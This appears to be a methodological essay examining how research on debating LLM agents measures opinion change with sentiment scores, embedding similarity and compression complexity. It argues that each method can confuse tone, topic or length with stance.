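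### A discussion about a fictional person

Sentiment scores measure opinions on some subjects better than others. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues had five agents discuss the question "What kind of person is Noah?" for 20 rounds. Noah is fictional, which keeps the models from relying on prior knowledge. Each agent started with one of five attitudes, from strongly positive to strongly negative, and wrote messages of under 100 words. The researchers scored the messages with Twitter-RoBERTa, a sentiment classifier trained on 124 million tweets.

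Sentiment and opinion nearly coincide here, because anyone who calls Noah kind has taken a positive position on him. They can still differ, as in "Noah stood up to the thugs who terrorised the school", which is a compliment despite its unpleasant words. The paper by He and colleagues doesn't report a comparison with human readers, which would show how often the classifier gets such messages wrong.

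They then looked for the weights W that best reproduced the scores, both for DeGroot's model and for an extension, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which agents also stay partly attached to their initial opinions. In groups where every agent used the same language model, DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's model almost perfectly, with a total error of 0.0087, while Mistral Large had an error of 1.1025. The Friedkin–Johnsen model also gives each agent a susceptibility to influence between 0 and 1, which here amounts to a measure of persuadability based on sentiment. Mistral Large had the highest average, at 0.98, and GPT-4o mini the lowest, at 0.82.

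The good fit is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. He and colleagues chose the weights after seeing the scores, whereas Yazici and colleagues set them in advance and tested a prediction. Once all five agents have the same score, DeGroot's model fits with any weights, because every weighted average of equal numbers is that number. A very low error may therefore only mean that a group quickly settled into one tone. In that case, the estimated weights depend on the few early rounds in which the scores still differed, and small errors by the sentiment classifier in those rounds could change the weights a lot.

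### Tests of sentiment as a substitute for stance

Research on social media has directly tested whether sentiment can substitute for opinion. For *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016), paid annotators labelled more than 4,000 tweets for their stance on one of five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. A few months later, annotators labelled the same tweets for positive or negative language, this time without seeing the target.

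The researchers then estimated how well a perfect sentiment program would predict stance. They used the human sentiment labels and, for each target, counted positive language as either support or opposition, whichever worked better. No real program would have that advantage. They measured success with the F-score, averaged over the categories "favour" and "against". The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only when a method finds most of the tweets in a category and wrongly includes few others.

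On all 1,249 test tweets together, predicting stance from perfect sentiment labels scored 57.2, while always guessing the most common stance on each target scored 65.2. Guessing does well on this measure because opposition was the most common stance on four of the targets and support on the fifth. When each target was scored separately and the results averaged, sentiment scored 53.1 and guessing 40.1, so sentiment does carry some information about stance. But a fairly simple classifier trained on the words and letter sequences in stance-labelled tweets scored higher on both measures (69.0 and 58.0), and adding features from sentiment word lists made it slightly worse.

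Sentiment was least useful when a tweet expressed an opinion about something other than the target, as about a third of them did. For example, the tweet "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" praises Bush, but readers can infer that its writer opposes Donald Trump. Perfect sentiment labels scored 65.3 on tweets about the target and 33.3 on tweets about something else. The trained classifier's score also fell, from 75.0 to 43.0.

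Agents in a debate respond to each other as well as to the question, so their messages often express sentiment about another agent's argument rather than about the question. In a debate over a car ban, "That was a careless and insulting argument" is negative about the previous speaker's reasoning, but its author could be for or against the ban, depending on which side the previous speaker took.

*Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (Aldayel and Magdy, 2019) examined the same tweets and added 6,324 replies about antisemitism, gender, immigration and LGBTQ issues. Annotators saw each reply with the tweet it answered. Over 56% of the supportive tweets and over 54% of the supportive replies used negative language. On LGBTQ issues, 30% of the replies were negative in sentiment, but only 7% expressed opposition.

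Sentiment and stance can differ in either direction, because people often support a cause by condemning what it opposes, or oppose one by praising what they think it threatens. "The biggest terror threat in the World is climate change" is negative, but it supports the view that climate change is a real concern. "Life is our first and most basic human right" is positive, but its author opposes legal abortion.

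These percentages come from people on Twitter and probably do not apply to agents. Chatbots tend to be polite, so they may express opposition in friendly words more often than support in angry ones.

Sentiment is a reasonable substitute for opinion when a text directly praises or blames its target. Product reviews are the usual example, and the messages about Noah are similar. Sentiment works less well for policies, which people can support by complaining about the current situation, and for texts that weigh advantages against disadvantages.

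Sentiment may differ between two camps for reasons other than their opinions. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (Zafeiropoulos, Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) compared 87,617 messages from eight pro-Israel and eight pro-Palestine channels. Both groups used the same vocabulary about deaths and victims, but the pro-Israel channels mostly wrote in the neutral style of a report, while the pro-Palestine channels wrote more negatively. The researchers link this difference to one side being the acting party and the other the affected party. If a channel on either side began to mourn its own dead, it would score as more negative even if its view of the conflict had not changed.

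### How VADER turns words into a score

VADER, the program behind the sentiment component of the Opinion Stability Index, is much simpler than the classifiers above. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) asked ten people to rate each of more than 9,000 words, abbreviations and emoticons from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). They kept just over 7,500 on which the raters agreed well enough. "Okay" has a value of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

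VADER measures the sentiment of tweets about as well as a person does. Its scores correlated at .881 with the average rating of 20 people, compared with .888 for a single person's ratings. This is evidence that VADER is valid for measuring sentiment in short texts, but not that it can measure stance, which Hutto and Gilbert did not set out to do.

Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the exact calculation for the version in NLTK, a popular programming library. The program looks up each word's value and adjusts it by a few rules. A negation such as "not" among the three preceding words multiplies the value by −0.74. In a text that contains "but", values before it are halved and values after it count one and a half times. Each exclamation mark, up to four, pushes the total 0.292 further in the direction it already has. The program adds everything up to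 a total x and rescales it:

score = x / √(x² + 15)

These rules can give a polite objection a high score. In "You make a great point and a good case, but the evidence leads elsewhere", the scores for "great" and "good" add up to 5, which the "but" rule halves to 2.5. If no other word counts, the sentence's final score is 0.54.

### The effect of length

VADER's formula does not divide by the number of words. A comment with a total of 2 scores 0.46, while one four times as long in the same tone has a total of 8 and scores 0.90. The score almost doubles even though the tone is the same. *About the Scoring*, in vaderSentiment's documentation, recommends the score as a measure for "a given sentence", and sentences vary much less in length than comments do.

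In the debates that Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues analysed, comments could be up to 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly 380 English words. Five uses of "good" with nothing negative to offset them are enough for a score of 0.93, so a comment of that length needs only one about every 75 words. This helps explain why most of the proprietary models' comments scored between 0.9 and 1.0 even though the models often disagreed openly with the human provocateur.

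The formula also shrinks changes near the ends of the scale. A fall in the score from 0.98 to 0.88 means that the total dropped from about 19 to about 7. A fall from 0.9 to 0.5 is four times as large, but the total only has to drop from 8 to just over 2. This could partly explain why sentiment varied less among the proprietary models than among the open ones. If the proprietary models wrote longer or more effusive comments, their scores would stay near the top of the scale, where even a large change in wording has little effect on the score.

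Length can therefore affect the Opinion Stability Index through its sentiment component as well. If an agent follows a long, friendly comment with a short, friendly one, its stability score drops somewhat because the second comment is shorter. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the scores would remove most of this effect, but the average would still measure tone rather than opinion.

### The four statements about the car ban

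The four example statements show how these problems combine. The table applies VADER's rules but, to keep the arithmetic simple, replaces its word values with round numbers: 2 for "support", "supporting" and "safer", −2 for "oppose", "damned" and "bloody", and 0 for all other words.

| Statement | Position on the ban | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Calm support | For | 4 | 0.72 |
| (b) Angry support | For | 0 | 0 |
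| (c) Long support | For | 10 | 0.93 |
| (d) Calm opposition | Against | 0 | 0 |

Statements (b) and (d) get the same score although they take opposite positions, so an agent that moved from (a) to (b) would appear to have changed its opinion as much as one that moved from (a) to (d). An agent that moved from (a) to (c) would appear to have become more supportive of the ban. Different word values would change these scores. For instance, a list that rated "ban" as negative would lower the score of anyone who named the proposal, including its supporters.

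The score of (d) also depends on how far "not" is from "safer". VADER's negation rule covers only the three words before a scored word, and in the claim that the ban "would not make the streets safer", "not" is four words before "safer". VADER therefore counts "safer" as positive. Removing "the" before "streets" would not change the meaning, but the rule would then apply and the score would fall from 0 to −0.67.

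## Embedding distance used as stance shift in agent debates

Word lists such as VADER's capture little of what a sentence means, so many researchers who study agent debates compare embeddings instead. The semantic component of the Opinion Stability Index does this, and some studies use only the distance between two embeddings. Researchers report a change of opinion if an agent's last statement is far from its first, and agreement if two agents' last statements are close together. Both conclusions assume that distance reflects the agents' positions and not just subject matter and wording.

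### How a program turns a sentence into an embedding

An embedding model, or *encoder*, splits a text into tokens and produces a list of several hundred numbers or more for each one. The numbers depend on the surrounding tokens, so "ban" gets different numbers in "the ban on cars" and "ban him from the club". Many encoders then average these lists into a single list for the whole text, a step known as pooling. To compare texts a and b, researchers take the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

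cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

Developers usually improve an encoder by contrastive training. They give it a text, a second text that should lie close to it, such as a paraphrase, and other texts that should lie further away. Training adjusts the network to make the first text's embedding more similar to the second's and less similar to the others. The choice of examples therefore determines what closeness means. If the distant texts mostly concern other subjects, an encoder can do well by recognising subjects, without learning to separate the two sides of one dispute.

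"I support the ban" and "I oppose the ban" share three of their four words. A simplified encoder might give each word a fixed vector and represent a sentence as the average of its word vectors. If the word vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, except that "support" and "oppose" have a cosine similarity of r, then the two sentences have a similarity of (3 + r) / 4. People use both verbs in much the same contexts, so r is probably well above 0. If r is 0.6, the sentences have a similarity of 0.9 despite their opposite meanings.

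The same simplification, with r set to 0 so that only identical words count, gives these results for the four statements about the car ban:

| Statement | Position on the ban | Similarity to (a) | Distance from (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) Angry support | For | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| (c) Long support | For | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| (d) Calm opposition | Against | 0.88 | 0.12 |

An agent that moved from (a) to (c) would appear to have changed its opinion more than one that moved from (a) to (d). Real encoders take context into account and should do better, but published tests suggest that many have the same weakness.

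### Opposite sides of the same subject

*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tests whether encoders place a sentence much closer to a paraphrase than to a simple negation. Most general-purpose encoders do not.

An embedding can contain information about negation that has little effect on its overall distance from another embedding. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that, in encoders for matching text with images, adding "not" moves an embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the embeddings with and without "not" have the same length, their cosine similarity is still 1 − 0.31² / 2, or about 0.95. Encoders for ordinary text may differ.

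Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested whether encoders could find arguments for or against a claim when the query specified the side. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three encoders they tried, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Retrieval that didn't distinguish between sides would get about 50% wrong if both were equally common. When the researchers removed words from the query one at a time, removing the word that specified the side changed the query's similarity to wrong-side arguments by only 0.036 on average. The words of the claim accounted for about three quarters of the encoder's total sensitivity.

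Some researchers want similarity to work this way. In argument mining, which extracts and organises arguments from text, a common task is to group arguments that make the same point. *Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Reimers, Schiller and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines similar arguments as ones that address the same aspect of a topic, such as the safety of nuclear energy. The definition doesn't mention which side an argument takes. Crowd workers rated 3,595 pairs of arguments on 28 topics and found no similarity in about 48% of the pairs. The task is hard even for people. When six experts rated 50 of the pairs, their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

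By this definition, two supporters of the car ban make dissimilar arguments if one discusses road deaths and the other air pollution. A supporter and an opponent make similar arguments if both discuss road deaths. Debates encourage this similarity between the two sides because opponents answer each other's points.

Reddit comments show the same tendency. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) analysed 6.06 million comments from two American political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Replies between camps were slightly closer in embedding space to the comments they answered than replies within a camp, after adjusting for the similarity of other comments in the thread. Part of the difference arose because people quoted their opponents more often, but a smaller difference remained when replies containing quotes were excluded.

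A writer's political side had very little effect on similarity overall. Liu and Shu found that the camps in r/AskConservatives were furthest apart in 2019. The distance they report for that year implies that two comments from the same camp were on average only about 0.007 more similar than two from opposite camps. The comments covered many subjects, so this figure cannot replace a comparison of opposed statements on one question, but it shows that other differences between texts can easily outweigh position.

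### Length and the choice of encoder

The main purpose of Liu and Shu's study was to re-examine an earlier result by Liu, who had found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The average similarity had risen by 0.0081 relative to its previous trend. Liu and Shu took 20,000 long comments, cut each to between 10 and 150 words and measured the average similarity at each length. They also measured the similarity of random pairs from the whole sample, and repeated the measurements with three encoders:

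| Encoder | Random pairs | Cut to 10 words | Cut to 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.924 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.125 to 0.151 at all lengths, with no steady trend | as for 10 words |

With DeBERTa, the model Liu had used in the earlier study, cutting the same comments at 150 words instead of 10 raised their similarity, and the increase was eight times as large as the reported effect. Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one from any camp and any month, matched only on approximate length. This reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals.

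*Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) also finds that lengthening documents makes their embeddings more similar, even if the documents are unrelated. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes this mainly to pooling, which averages passages with different meanings, rather than to length itself. If so, a long comment that covers several points would be affected more than one that repeats a single point.

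Not every encoder has this problem. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) looks for correlations between text length and each of the 368 numbers in one encoder's embeddings, and finds none strong enough to change cosine similarity much. Many weak correlations could still add up to a larger change, but mpnet's results also suggest that the effect of length depends heavily on the encoder.

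A more basic objection is that cosine similarity can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple linear models that recommend products. These models predict a user's interest in an item by multiplying the user's numbers by the item's numbers and adding the results. With one common training method, a developer could triple the first number of every item and divide the first number of every user by three without changing any prediction, but the cosine similarities would change. Two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a similarity of 0, but at (3, 1) and (3, −1) they have a similarity of 0.8. In an extreme case, rescaling makes every item similar only to itself.

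Steck and colleagues expect deep neural networks to have similar problems, but their proof covers only linear models. Bouhsine replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) that the ambiguity disappears if developers use a suitable training objective and keep all embeddings at length 1. Encoders trained directly on cosine similarity come closer to this condition, so the proof is not a strong reason to distrust them. Even a well-defined similarity may mostly reflect whether two texts share a subject, and this is a bigger problem for measuring opinions.

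*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes a simple check of whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder. Readers can apply such a check to a study only if they know which encoder the researchers used.

### Agreement in 362 debates

Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, used embeddings to measure both agreement and opinion change. Two agents debated 362 topics from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. Both ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. One played an analyst who relied on evidence and the other an ethicist who focused on values, while a neutral moderator supervised them. Reza defines agreement as the cosine similarity between the agents' final stances, and an agent's "total stance shift" as the cosine distance between its initial and final beliefs.

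Agreement averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza concludes that the agents naturally tend to seek consensus, since nobody told them to.

But 0.88 is hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't name the encoder or report what two opposed statements on the same topic would score. Liu and Shu's average for two random Reddit comments is higher than 0.88 with DeBERTa and far lower with mpnet. Some debates in a further experiment scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so Reza probably used an encoder more like mpnet or BGE. If so, the agents' final statements were much more alike than unrelated texts. But two statements on the same topic would be more alike than unrelated texts whichever sides they took.

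The missing figure would be easy to find. The same model could write one statement for and one against each of the 362 claims, at about the length of the agents' final statements. A score of 0.88 would be good evidence of agreement if these pairs averaged 0.5, but almost no evidence if they averaged 0.85.

Even if the agents really agreed, that would not show that the debate caused it. Reza gave them personas but no positions, and both used the same model with a setting that keeps answers fairly predictable. They might have written similar statements without reading each other's arguments. Statements that the agents wrote separately would provide a baseline.

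The increase from 0.880 to 0.892 is also weak evidence that longer debates deepen consensus. The standard deviation across debates was about 0.08, so the increase is only about twice its standard error if the two sets of debates are independent. Reza does not report whether the final statements were longer after seven rounds, and greater length alone could raise their similarity.

Reza also found that the arguments within a debate became more alike after the first round, and described this as a funnel towards the main points of contention. Agents can narrow a discussion without agreeing. Liu and Shu examined comments around 30 major political events and found that similarity rose in every group during the week of an event and the week after. The rise came from a shared topic and vanished once they removed the main direction along which that week's comments varied. Two agents that spend seven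 rounds on the cost of a policy will probably use more of the same words, even if they still disagree about whether the policy is worth the money.

This explanation also fits another result. Reza found no significant difference between contentious and less contentious topics in how widely the agreement scores varied, and takes this as a sign that the tendency towards consensus is robust. However, the test compared the spread of the scores, so it could miss a difference in their average. And if the scores mostly reflect a shared subject, there is little reason to expect contentious topics to score differently.

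The further experiment provides better evidence because it compares two conditions. Reza had agents based on a larger model, gpt-oss-20B, play contrarians on 100 topics, with either a neutral moderator or one that encouraged them to build consensus. With the neutral moderator, many debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. With the consensus-building moderator, most scores were between 0.8 and 0.95. The encoder and the agents' personas were the same in both conditions, so the moderator probably changed what the agents wrote. The agents may have moved towards each other's positions or repeated the moderator's phrases about common ground. Their own ratings of how much internal conflict they felt when updating a belief hardly differed, at 0.182 and 0.185 with the neutral moderator and 0.183 and 0.186 with the consensus-building one.

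### The perfect score and the largest shift

One debate reached an agreement score of exactly 1.000. The agents debated the claim that the TSA, which screens passengers at American airports, is a waste of money and should be abolished. Their similarity rose from 0.715 after the first round to 0.952 after the second and 1.000 after the third. Reza presents this as ideal consensus and "complete semantic agreement".

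A score that rounds to 1.000 means the angle between the two embeddings is less than two degrees. Two people who agreed completely would rarely score this high if they wrote their own paragraphs, because they would choose different words and examples. The agents' final statements were probably identical or nearly so. One agent may have copied the other, both may have copied the moderator, or the program may have saved the same text for both by mistake. If an agent deliberately adopted the other's statement, that would count as agreement in expressed position. Reading the two statements would show which of these happened, whereas the score would be about the same in each case.

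The largest stance shift in the study, 0.596, came from a debate that opened with a racist claim blaming black people for the decline of Detroit and other American cities. Nearly all of the shift, 0.557, occurred in the first round. The agents' final statements had a similarity of 0.993. Reza describes the debate as a case of successful "de-biasing and persuasion".

This interpretation requires the agents to have held the racist view at the start, but the paper doesn't specify which text counts as an agent's initial belief. znreza's *Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation Framework*, the documentation for Reza's code, describes a list of each agent's beliefs that begins with an entry marked "Initial", but gives no example of that entry. The entry could be a view the agent wrote before the debate, a sentence from its instructions or the opening claim itself.

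If the shift was measured from the opening claim, it is the distance between a racist statement and what the agents said about it. Agents that rejected the claim from the start would then show the largest change of opinion in the study without changing their minds. Reza's description of a correction away from the "initial biased premise" fits this possibility. The agents' similarity to each other was also already 0.859 after one round, as it would be if both had rejected the claim.

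The results from a program that detects social bias are weak evidence that one agent started from the racist view. The program flagged one of the two agents' arguments in the first round and none afterwards, but the average bias score in the first round of the TSA debate was also 0.5, and an argument that repeats a racist claim in order to reject it could trigger such a detector. Reza has published the code and results, so other researchers could compare the initial entry with the opening claim.

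Reza's example of polarisation is a debate about whether film critics judge films by ideology, in which similarity fell from 0.793 to 0.726 and then rose to 0.770. Reza describes this as a progressive decrease, but similarity partly recovered, and the net fall of 0.023 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.081 between debates. The agents' statements also moved by 0.11 to 0.13 in every round. A run in which each agent restated its view without hearing from the other would show how much of this movement is ordinary rewording.

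### Agents that give a number as well as a text

A study that collects both opinion ratings and texts can show whether text similarity changes with opinion. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) ran discussions among 50 agents based on Llama 3.2. Up to ten agents always held the most favourable opinion, +2 on a scale from −2 to +2. The others started at −1, 0 or +1 and could move by at most one step per round. After each of ten rounds, every agent rated its opinion and gave a short justification.

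The researchers ran each combination of topic and number of biased agents 15 times. They measured how far the neutral agents' numbers had moved by the end. They also used SBERT, a popular family of sentence encoders, to measure how similar the neutral agents' final justifications were to those of the biased agents.

Adding biased agents generally increased both measures, but the measures diverged across topics. With ten biased agents, neutral agents moved by 1.49 points on AI safety regulation and by 1.92 on climate change, yet similarity was highest for AI safety regulation and lowest for climate change. A researcher using only the embeddings would have concluded that the biased agents had the most influence on the topic where opinions moved least. The differences in similarity may only reflect how varied each topic's usual vocabulary is.

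The measures also diverged within a single topic, immigration. When the number of biased agents rose from six to eight, the average shift fell from 1.88 to 1.79, while similarity kept rising. A drop that small could be random variation, so the comparison between topics is stronger evidence.

Berjawi and colleagues conclude that agents adopt the biased group's rhetoric more fully than its opinions. They warn that someone who monitored only the texts would overestimate how much the agents agreed. The warning is reasonable for monitoring by similarity, though a person who read the justifications might still notice the disagreement. The evidence doesn't show that the agents' language changed before their opinions did, because the researchers measured similarity only in the final round, as they acknowledge.

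The baseline for similarity is also unclear. The formula compares each neutral agent with the biased agents, so it can't be applied when there are none, but the paper reports low similarity for that condition too. It would be more useful to compare neutral agents within a single discussion, to see whether those that ended at +2 wrote justifications closer to the biased agents' than those that ended at 0 did. The study collected the data for this but reports only averages.

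### Giving the score a direction

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* solves one problem of embedding distance by comparing each message with two reference texts. One states a claim, for instance that human activities cause climate change. The other puts "It is not true that" in front of it. The researchers then calculate

z = sim(message, for) − sim(message, against)

where sim is cosine similarity. An agent whose score falls from 0.4 to −0.2 has moved towards opposition, which a single distance could not reveal.

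Subtraction also removes much of the subject's influence. If all embeddings have length 1, z is the dot product of the message's embedding and the difference between the two reference embeddings, so anything the reference texts share, including most of their subject matter, cancels out. With an ordinary encoder, however, the remaining difference may be small. If the reference texts have a similarity of 0.95, its length is only √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32, and every message scores between −0.32 and 0.32. Small differences in wording could then affect the score as much as position does.

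*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* uses a stance-aware encoder that Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil introduced in 2024. Such encoders are generally trained contrastively, which moves a text's embedding closer to one example and further from another. The close example takes the same side as the text, and the distant one takes the opposite side on the same topic. Recognising the topic doesn't help tell the two examples apart, so the encoder has to learn what separates the sides.

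Sparacino and colleagues trained their encoders on examples of this kind. The share of wrong-side results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 39.7% to 2% on new arguments from the same dataset. Removing the word that named the side changed the query's similarity to wrong-side arguments by 0.238, up from 0.036 before training. But the encoder became worse at recognising the topic. In a test on arguments written by GPT-5, the share of results that took the requested side but concerned another claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. The researchers found that the encoders had come to rely too much on words such as "supports" and "refutes".

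An opinion score could inherit this fault. A supporter of the climate claim might write "It is not true that the sun explains the warming", which agrees with the "for" text but begins with the same words as the "against" text. A stance-trained encoder should handle such a sentence better than an ordinary encoder would, but measuring how often it succeeds requires comparing its results with human readers' judgments.

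The human ratings that showed the scores are noisier for sceptical messages covered only Llama 3.1 agents discussing climate change. They don't show how well the score works for the other topics (vaccines and gun control) or the other models (Qwen3 and Gemma 3).

The researchers also tried different wordings of the reference texts. For Gemma on gun control and Llama on climate change, rewording mainly stretched or compressed the scale. For Qwen on vaccines, the scores from different wordings agreed less well but still correlated strongly. This is good evidence that the scores are reliable, but weaker evidence that they are valid, because scores based on two wordings of one claim could be wrong about the same sceptical messages in the same way.

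### The pull towards a default opinion

The study's main finding is that agents drift towards an opinion that depends on the model and the topic. Thirty agents exchanged posts on random networks, and each began with one of five opinions, from complete opposition to strong belief. The researchers tried to predict the scores with several equations. The most complete one has the form

next score = w₁ × own score + w₂ × neighbours' average + w₃ × starting score + w₄ × b

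where the weights add up to 1, and b is a constant that represents the default opinion. A further setting lets agents give more weight to neighbours with similar opinions, but it made little difference.

For Llama on gun control, the weights are 0.67 for the agent's own score, 0.29 for b, and below 0.04 for each of the other two terms. The value of b is 0.85, so an agent at −0.5 whose neighbours average 0 would move to about −0.11 in one step. Across all models and topics, the weight of b ranges from 0.17 to 0.37, and the weight of the starting score never exceeds 0.04.

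Including b reduced the cumulative error in the group's average score by up to 88%, from 1.56 to 0.19 for Llama on vaccines. But for Gemma on climate change, the error fell by only about 14%, and the predicted distribution of opinions became slightly less accurate. The researchers caution that b may reflect several things, including how they measured stance.

The starting score is one possible source of error. Until an agent publishes its first post, the study scores the prompt that assigned the agent's opinion. An opponent's prompt states that the user is "completely opposed" to the claim, whereas a post usually argues less directly. One of the study's sample posts cites a link between carbon dioxide and El Niño to suggest that natural variation may matter more than people thought. A reader would recognise this post as sceptical, but the encoder may place it closer to the middle than the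 prompt.

Suppose half the agents support a claim, half oppose it, and none of them change position. If the supporters' prompts score 0.8 and the opponents' prompts score −0.8, the average starts at 0. If the supporters' posts also score 0.8 but the opponents' posts score only −0.2, the average rises to 0.3 once everyone has posted. An equation that only averages existing scores would predict roughly 0 throughout. Adding a constant to the equation would remove most of the error, even though no opinion had changed.

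The timing would also match. Agents post at random times, and each keeps its prompt's score until its first post. If 30% of the agents that have not yet posted do so at each step, the group's average moves 30% of the remaining distance to its final value at each step, which is the same path that a default opinion with a weight of 0.3 would produce.

Uneven scoring could create an apparent shift towards support even without the prompts. If opposing messages score −0.2, neutral ones 0.5 and supportive ones 0.8, a group split evenly between opponents and supporters averages 0.3. If everyone then becomes neutral, the average rises to 0.5. The group has compromised, but the higher average looks like a move towards support.

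Random errors in the scores can increase the weight of b, because an agent that scores unusually low once will probably score higher next time and so appear to return to the average. But these errors largely cancel out across 30 agents and can't shift the group's average steadily in one direction, so they can't explain the 88% reduction, which concerns that average.

Some of the pull is probably real, because agents also drift in studies that do not use embeddings to measure opinion. In Berjawi and colleagues' study, neutral agents moved towards support even without biased agents, by 0.66 points on vaccine mandates, 0.78 on immigration and 0.77 on climate change. They moved only 0.02 on AI safety regulation. These agents chose their own scores, so neither indirect wording nor a prompt scored as a message can explain the drift. Yazici and colleagues also found that groups settled on opinions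 that their starting positions did not predict, although their scoring also raises questions.

The default also differs between models on the same topic. On gun control, b is 0.40 for Gemma, 0.64 for Qwen and 0.85 for Llama. A scoring error that affected all posts equally would not produce such differences, but one that depended on each model's style could.

The size of the pull is therefore less certain than its existence. Refitting the equations without the scores from before each agent's first post would remove the effect of the prompts. Having people rate posts from all stages of the discussions, including enough sceptical posts, would show how uneven the scoring is.

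Reversing the claim would provide another test. b is positive for all nine combinations of model and topic, which could mean that the models favour all three claims, or that posts in general resemble a plain statement more than one that begins "It is not true that". If the "for" text were "Human activities do not cause climate change", b would become negative if it measured a default opinion, but stay positive if it measured how the posts are written.

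## Compressed length used as a sign of changed or converging views

Some researchers measure how much a program can compress a text, which is a cruder property than the text's embedding. They treat a change in it as a sign that a speaker has changed or that a group is converging. The complexity component of the Opinion Stability Index, which has a weight of 0.3, is one example.

### Three measures of the information in a text

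A file that repeats "ban " a thousand times is 4,000 characters long, but a one-line program can print it. Random letters usually have no description shorter than themselves. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No program can calculate this length for every text, but *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues, 2016) explains that any short description of a text sets an upper limit on it. A compressed file is such a description, so its size gives a rough estimate of the information needed to reproduce the text exactly, regardless of what the text means.

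The simplest measure is the *gzip ratio*. Gzip is a common compression program that replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier occurrences. The ratio is C(x) / |x|, where C(x) is the compressed size of text x and |x| is its original size. Some researchers invert the ratio, so that a higher value means more repetition. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses the inverted ratio to measure how varied a model's arguments are, which doesn't require knowing what position the arguments support.

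*Normalized compression distance* (NCD) compares two texts by compressing them separately and then joined together:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the joined text to 600, the distance is (600 − 400) / 500 = 0.4. Texts that share most of their wording score near 0, and unrelated texts score near 1. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) predicts that better compressors will give better distances, but *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) cites a text classification experiment in which stronger compression did not improve accuracy. Gzip finds repeated strings only within a 32 KB window, or very roughly 5,500 English words.

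The Opinion Stability Index uses the *block decomposition method*, which cuts a string of bits into short blocks and looks up a complexity value for each. Researchers obtained these values by running huge numbers of very small programs and counting how often each block came out. A block that many programs produce gets a low value. The method then adds up

score = Σ (cᵢ + log₂ nᵢ)

over the different kinds of block, where cᵢ is the value for a kind and nᵢ is how often it occurs. Repetition adds little. A kind that occurs eight times contributes its value once, plus 3 bits.

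### The missing link to opinion

These measures can measure opinion change only if the structure of an agent's text changes when its opinion does and otherwise stays much the same. In their supplement, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue that people who change their opinion often rethink their arguments, which can alter the structure of what they write. This is plausible in some cases. But an agent also changes the structure of its text when it adds a second argument for its old position, and it may switch sides by reusing the same sentences with a few words changed.

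Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues do not test the link between compressed length and views, and a direct test may not exist. Other researchers who apply compression to agents' text have mostly used it to study repetition, variety or authorship. A test would not be difficult. For each of many propositions, an agent could write several statements in favor and several against, all of the same length. If the link holds, the scores of two statements should differ more when they take opposite sides than when they agree.

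### Sixteen kinds of block

The small block size causes a further problem for the block decomposition method in the opinion study. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues turn each character into 8 bits and cut the result into blocks of 4 bits. The letter "a" is 01100001, which gives the blocks 0110 and 0001. There are only 2⁴ = 16 possible blocks, and most reasonably long comments will contain all of them.

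If a comment has N blocks in total and kind i makes up a share pᵢ of them, then nᵢ = pᵢN and the score becomes

score = Σ cᵢ + 16 log₂ N + Σ log₂ pᵢ

The first term is the same for every comment that contains all 16 kinds. The last term depends on the mix of letters, which varies little between English texts of reasonable length. Most of the difference between two comments therefore comes from the middle term, the logarithm of length. Doubling a comment's length without changing its mix of letters adds one bit for each kind, or 16 bits in total.

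The index uses only differences between scores, so the first term cancels out, leaving only a count of half-characters. The cancelled term contains everything researchers learned from running the small programs, which is the method's main advantage over ordinary compression.

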